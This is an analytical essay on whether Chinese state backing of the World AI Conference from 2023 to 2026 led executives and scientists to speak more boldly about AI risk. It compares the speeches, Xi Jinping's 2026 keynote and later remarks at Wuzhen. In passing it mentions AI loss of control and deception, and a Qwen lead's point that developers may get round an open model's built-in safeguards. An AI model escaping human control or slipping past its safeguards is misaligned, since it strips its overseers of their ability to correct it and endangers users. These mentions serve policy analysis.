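The conference released its two official texts on opening mornings, too late to have much effect on that year's speeches. The 2024 speeches therefore mainly show whether executives spoke more boldly about risk after Xi Jinping's October 2023 Initiative, and the 2025 speeches show whether they did so after the Declaration and the party's Third Plenum. Executives' boldest statements on stage were no bolder than before in either year.

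Official talk of AI risk at WAIC is also older than the Declaration. Thome quotes Xi's letter to the first conference, in 2018, as saying that AI would bring "new issues" in areas such as law, security, employment and ethics. Li Qiang's 2024 speech used almost the same list. Executives could therefore quote Xi on AI's problems in general terms for years before Li's speech. If the state gave any new permission after 2023, it was for talk about more serious or specific dangers.

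Two company heads spoke in more than one year, so their remarks can be roughly compared over time. Xu Li of SenseTime was at level 0 in 2023 and 2024 and reached level 2 in 2025 with a remark about car collisions. Yan Junjie of MiniMax fell from level 2 in 2024 to level 0 in 2025. Permission does not explain why two people in such similar positions moved in opposite directions.

Some events outside the conference better fit the idea that official statements gave company leaders permission to be bolder about risk. Zhou Hongyi of 360 made his only known level 3 remark in November 2023, three weeks after Xi announced the Initiative. Seventeen companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, five months after the plenum, and a StepFun co-founder signed the Shanghai Consensus the following July. However, Zhipu had already signed the stricter Seoul commitments in May 2024, before either the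 Declaration or the plenum. Companies in several countries signed the Seoul commitments, so a worldwide trend explains Zhipu's decision at least as well as anything Chinese officials had said.

### Did it depend on who was speaking?

The gap between scientists and executives is the clearest pattern in the record, and it supports the view that the organisers shaped what was said about risk by choosing who spoke on which topic. In 2024 they gave Andrew Yao a panel on AI as a double-edged sword and put Robin Li on the industry stage. If they had swapped the two, Yao would probably have said less about human extinction, and Li might have said something about risk. Li did speak about preventing risk at Nishan in 2023, where safety was the subject.

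Selection is a weaker explanation for 2025. Yan and Xu both gave keynotes at the Main Forum, where other speakers warned of loss of control, and nobody has shown that the organisers chose Yan's and Xu's subjects. Yan spoke about who would own AGI but did not discuss how people would control it, though his subject gave him an obvious opening to do so.

Permission could still explain why Chinese scientists became bolder. They reached level 3 at the first WAIC that Li Qiang attended as premier, and in 2025 the head of a state-affiliated think tank and an engineer who had briefed the Politburo also reached it. But Yao was already worried before the premier's first visit, so permission may only have helped scientists voice an existing concern at a conference in China.

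Business interest predicts fairly well which harms executives named. Five of the rated company speakers reached level 2 on stage over the three years, and three of them, Tang Daosheng, Xu Li and Luo Jianlan, had a product to promote or defend. The other two, Yang Hua and Yan, are exceptions.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that executives kept quiet because they feared their hosts. The Sinica podcast episode *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) calls WAIC "Shanghai's baby" and describes the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen as run by the internet regulator. If executives mainly feared the regulator, they should have been more guarded at Wuzhen, but several said more there. The comparison is imperfect because the regulator also co-hosts WAIC, and Zhou's boldest remarks at Wuzhen came in an interview.

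### Did any executive name a risk missing from the official text?

The best evidence that state hosting gave company leaders permission to speak, rather than lines to repeat, is a remark that goes beyond what officials have said. Timing and choice of speaker help less, because both explanations predict much the same pattern. Suppose the premier warns about deepfakes in July and a founder does so in September. The founder may feel freer to speak or may just be repeating the premier. But if the founder adds that the company's own video generator makes deepfakes easier, or that a future model might hide its abilities from testers, repetition doesn't explain the addition, because a company that wanted only to sound loyal would have no reason to risk saying it.

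The added risk also has to be one that an executive might have hesitated to mention before. Yan's remark about copyright in 2024 went beyond the Declaration, and the collisions and robot malfunctions that Xu and Luo mentioned in 2025 were not in the Action Plan. But these are ordinary commercial problems, and executives had named similar ones in 2023, when the conference had no official text, so official permission does not explain why they were mentioned.

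The two company figures who signed the Shanghai Consensus, Zhu Yibo of StepFun and Tian Tian of RealAI, come closest to passing the test. By signing, they went further than the conference's two texts, neither of which mentions deception or loss of control. But they did not go further than the state's cybersecurity standards committee, which had mentioned both in guidance published in 2024.

There is also little evidence from these years that executives were repeating official language about risk. Zhang Wang of SenseTime followed the Declaration closely in 2024, but most executives ignored such language altogether. Yan and Xu did not even cite the safety commitments their companies had signed.

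Failing this test does not prove that executives lacked permission, since they might feel free to discuss a danger but not want to. Press summaries also bias the result, because a reporter short of space may keep the official phrases and cut an unusual example.

### Why three conferences cannot settle the cause

Too much changed at once to isolate the effect of state hosting. Between July 2023 and July 2024, the premier started attending, the Foreign Ministry became a host, the conference issued its first governance text, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and AI models became much more capable. If executives had started warning about loss of control in 2024, any of these changes could have been the reason. The conference also can't be compared with a similar Chinese one without the same rise in official backing, because none exists, and most of the executives on stage changed each year.

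Speakers may also influence the state. Zheng Nanning had briefed the Politburo before his 2025 warning, and a planning official cited Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law at that year's conference. If scientists persuade officials that a risk is serious, the official statements that seem to permit bolder talk are partly a result of earlier warnings.

Full transcripts and the organisers' invitations would help more than another year of press summaries because they would show what each speaker was asked to discuss. It would also help to compare what an executive told customers shortly before and after an official speech.

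### Xi Jinping's speech in 2026

The 2026 conference is another useful test because it had very strong official backing. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li had proposed a year earlier. Xi opened the conference the next morning, attending in person for the first time.

One of the four main points in Xi's speech was about risk. In the official English version, *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he told countries to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously and to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also objected to countries that stretch national security too far in AI, a complaint probably directed at the United States.

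At the end, Xi called on people to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation Sinica quotes. This barely reaches level 3, because he named loss of control but did not describe how it might happen.

Specialists disagreed about how significant the phrase was. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati said that he had already raised loss of control in January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. She thought "inherent" risks might refer to flaws in model design, but saw no clear evidence that China's leaders shared foreign researchers' worries about misaligned AI. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech used a broader idea of human control that included preserving people's own judgement. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group saw a subtle but meaningful shift, because leaders had usually mentioned safety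 near the end of their remarks or in a brief list with other topics.

An executive in the hall would therefore have known that "loss of control" was now an acceptable phrase, but not exactly which danger Xi meant by it. Samm Sacks wrote in the same forum that companies interpret such speeches as policy guidance and may benefit from aligning with them. That gives companies more reason to repeat the words than to add to them.

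### What company heads said in 2026

Yin Qi, the chairman of StepFun, gave the most prominent company speech. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference Committee's *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026) lists it in the morning session of the Main Forum, right after a keynote by Richard Sutton, the Turing Award winner who had called fear of AI exaggerated. According to the financial newspaper STAR Market Daily, Yin said that models could now work on their own for dozens of hours and that the industry stood at the foot of the AGI peak. He expected agents to have their own identities and credit records, find partners and make deals.

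According to 郑 (2026), in *直击WAIC*, Yin also said the industry had three questions to answer: whom an agent acts for, who is responsible for what it does, and how to keep its identity trustworthy, its permissions under control and its actions traceable. An agent that spends its owner's money without permission would raise all three. Yin described no such case, so his remarks fall between levels 1 and 2.

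These questions go further than anything StepFun's chief executive was reported to have said in 2024, but they were well within the official agenda. In May, regulators had issued guidance on agents that included plans to explore digital identities for them, and the conference released an initiative on trust between agents on the day Yin spoke. StepFun was also showing a new phone with a built-in agent and listed safety among the agent's main features. Yin could therefore have been repeating official themes or serving StepFun's business interests, and either would explain the remarks as well as the idea that state hosting gave company leaders permission to speak more boldly.

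The state news agency Xinhua collected reactions to Xi's speech. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, said the company should put the speech into practice and work with developers around the world so that AI innovation could flourish "in a responsible way", which is level 1. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, strongly agreed that AI should benefit the whole world, and named no danger. Even Zhou Bowen, who had warned of loss of control in 2024, mostly repeated Xi's image of AI as a horse that should run both fast and steadily. The article was meant to show support for Xi, so the reactions were bound to sound repetitive.

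The Shanghai business newspaper Yicai gathered comments from nearly 30 Chinese and foreign business leaders on the opening day. Because the newspaper collected them rather than the organisers, the comments are a useful check on selection. In the English version, *Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China’s AI Sector* (Peng, Ning and colleagues, 2026), none of the Chinese leaders names a specific harm that AI might do.

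Zhipu told the newspaper that true security comes from openness rather than isolation. The remark suits a company that publishes its models for others to use and fits Xi's support for open source. The longer Chinese version, *30位企业家致WAIC* (彭, 宁 and colleagues, 2026), adds that Zhipu was going all out for AGI. It mentions no danger in pursuing AGI, although nine months earlier Zhipu's chief executive had signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence.

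Tony Li of Keenon Robotics asked for a framework to assess the safety of humanoid robots, under the new cooperation organisation. He also wanted China to turn its early lead into leadership on global standards, so Chinese robot makers would gain from the rules he proposed. Yang Zaifei of the software company Haizhi said that AI must not compromise safety or accuracy in finance, energy and manufacturing. Both remarks are level 1.

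China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) reports that chip executives at the Main Forum wanted closer cooperation between Chinese companies, and it reports no warning from them. The highest level of risk talk by a company head in these accounts is therefore slightly lower than in any of the previous three years, although this conference had the strongest official backing. More complete records could easily change this finding.

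### What observers found

Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the 2026 conference for the Asia Society, reported that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. His account, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), rests mainly on conversations with people he does not name.

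If he is right, many executives may have said little about losing control of AI because they seldom thought about it. Graylin also reports that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work". Someone who defines it that way may worry about jobs but has less reason to consider whether AI could resist its developers.

The laboratories did talk about safety when it helped their case for buying chips. Several people told Graylin that American limits on computing power make AI less safe, because laboratories with fewer resources are more likely to cut corners on testing. This may well be true, but it is also a risk that Chinese companies would have a business interest in raising, since the solution is for the United States to sell them more chips.

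In the same collection, Paul Triolo described a "major evolution" in thinking about safety since 2025. One leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Most of Triolo's evidence concerns the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and other institutes, though he also saw major developers taking part in technical workshops. His account is therefore compatible with Graylin's, since the institutes had changed a good deal and the companies' own priorities much less.

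The safety sessions were consistent with this. Loss of control of agents was one of the three main themes of a forum on 19 July, according to a notice on the news site Sina. Concordia AI later published the forum's main lessons under a headline that named Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen and three other experts, none of whom runs a company that develops AI. Fudan University scholars released a report on the risks of superintelligence at another forum, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026).

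Meanwhile, many companies seemed more concerned with making AI cheaper to run, according to Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up*. The event's commercial side had also kept growing, with more than 1,100 exhibitors and pitch sessions for 180 start-ups.

The worldwide trend was strong that summer. In the weeks before WAIC, the G7 invited the heads of AI companies to meet its leaders, and the United Nations held its first global dialogue on governing AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that most groups that sent written comments to the UN ranked safety first, and only governments ranked help for developing countries above it. If this trend were the main influence on Chinese executives, their speeches in Shanghai should have shown more of it. The trend explains the scientists' sessions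 better than it explains the executives' speeches.

### How convincing is permission?

The idea that the state gave companies permission to talk more boldly about risk looks most convincing if the effects take months to appear. Xi spoke in July 2026, and by early September China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and biological risks, according to headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter. The newsletter's headlines that autumn also mention a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi in cyberattacks. This timing is consistent with the speech having changed the companies' plans, but doesn't prove that it did.

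At the state-run Wuzhen conference in November, staff from two major developers discussed the dangers of their own companies' approach, according to the state news site 光明网 (*从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全*, 2026). Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, said that malice could come from people or from AI itself, and that open-source release might make safety problems worse. Gao's colleagues were limiting some abilities of DeepSeek's open models for that reason.

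Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, agreed, explaining that a company cannot recall an open model once people have copied it, so it cannot fix a fault for every user as it could with a closed model. Liu added that an open model runs without the company's external filters and that other developers may find ways around its built-in safeguards.

These remarks are the best evidence in the record that state hosting allowed bolder talk about risk. Both companies had built much of their reputation on open models, and Xi had just praised open source, so neither speaker was simply repeating Xi or advertising a product. Gao's comment about limiting DeepSeek's models also comes closer to accepting a limit on the speaker's own firm than anything an executive reportedly said at WAIC.

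These examples are limited evidence, partly because Gao and Liu are technical staff and were on a panel already discussing the safety of open source. At Wuzhen a year earlier, before Xi's speech, a DeepSeek researcher had predicted mass unemployment, so the company's staff did not need Xi's example to be gloomy there. Open models had also become a policy question by then, since Beijing was introducing export controls on AI. A company that explains how it already limits its models may hope to avoid stricter rules.

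What executives said on 17 July is the main evidence against the idea that state hosting licensed bolder talk about risk. Xi had gone further on AI risk in public than ever before, yet company heads responded in general terms or not at all. In 2023, when no premier attended and there was no official text, Tang Daosheng and Yang Hua had both named specific harms. Senior guests may even make executives more careful, because a clumsy remark in front of the president could do a company far more harm than one at an ordinary trade fair.

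But even if Xi's speech made executives feel freer to talk boldly about risk, they would have had little chance to do so that day. Yin must have prepared most of his speech before he heard Xi's, Xinhua wanted praise, and Yicai was asking about the future of the industry.

The autumn evidence therefore deserves more weight than the reactions on the day, and it gives some support to the idea that state permission led to bolder talk. It does not show that hosting the conference mattered, since Xi could have given the same speech in Beijing. For company heads at WAIC itself, a lack of motive explains the record better than a lack of permission. The scientists used their freedom to talk about risk, while most executives came to sell products and, if Graylin is right, did not see loss of control as a pressing problem. The 2027 conference should be a fairer test, because executives will have had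 a year to decide how to respond to Xi's speech.
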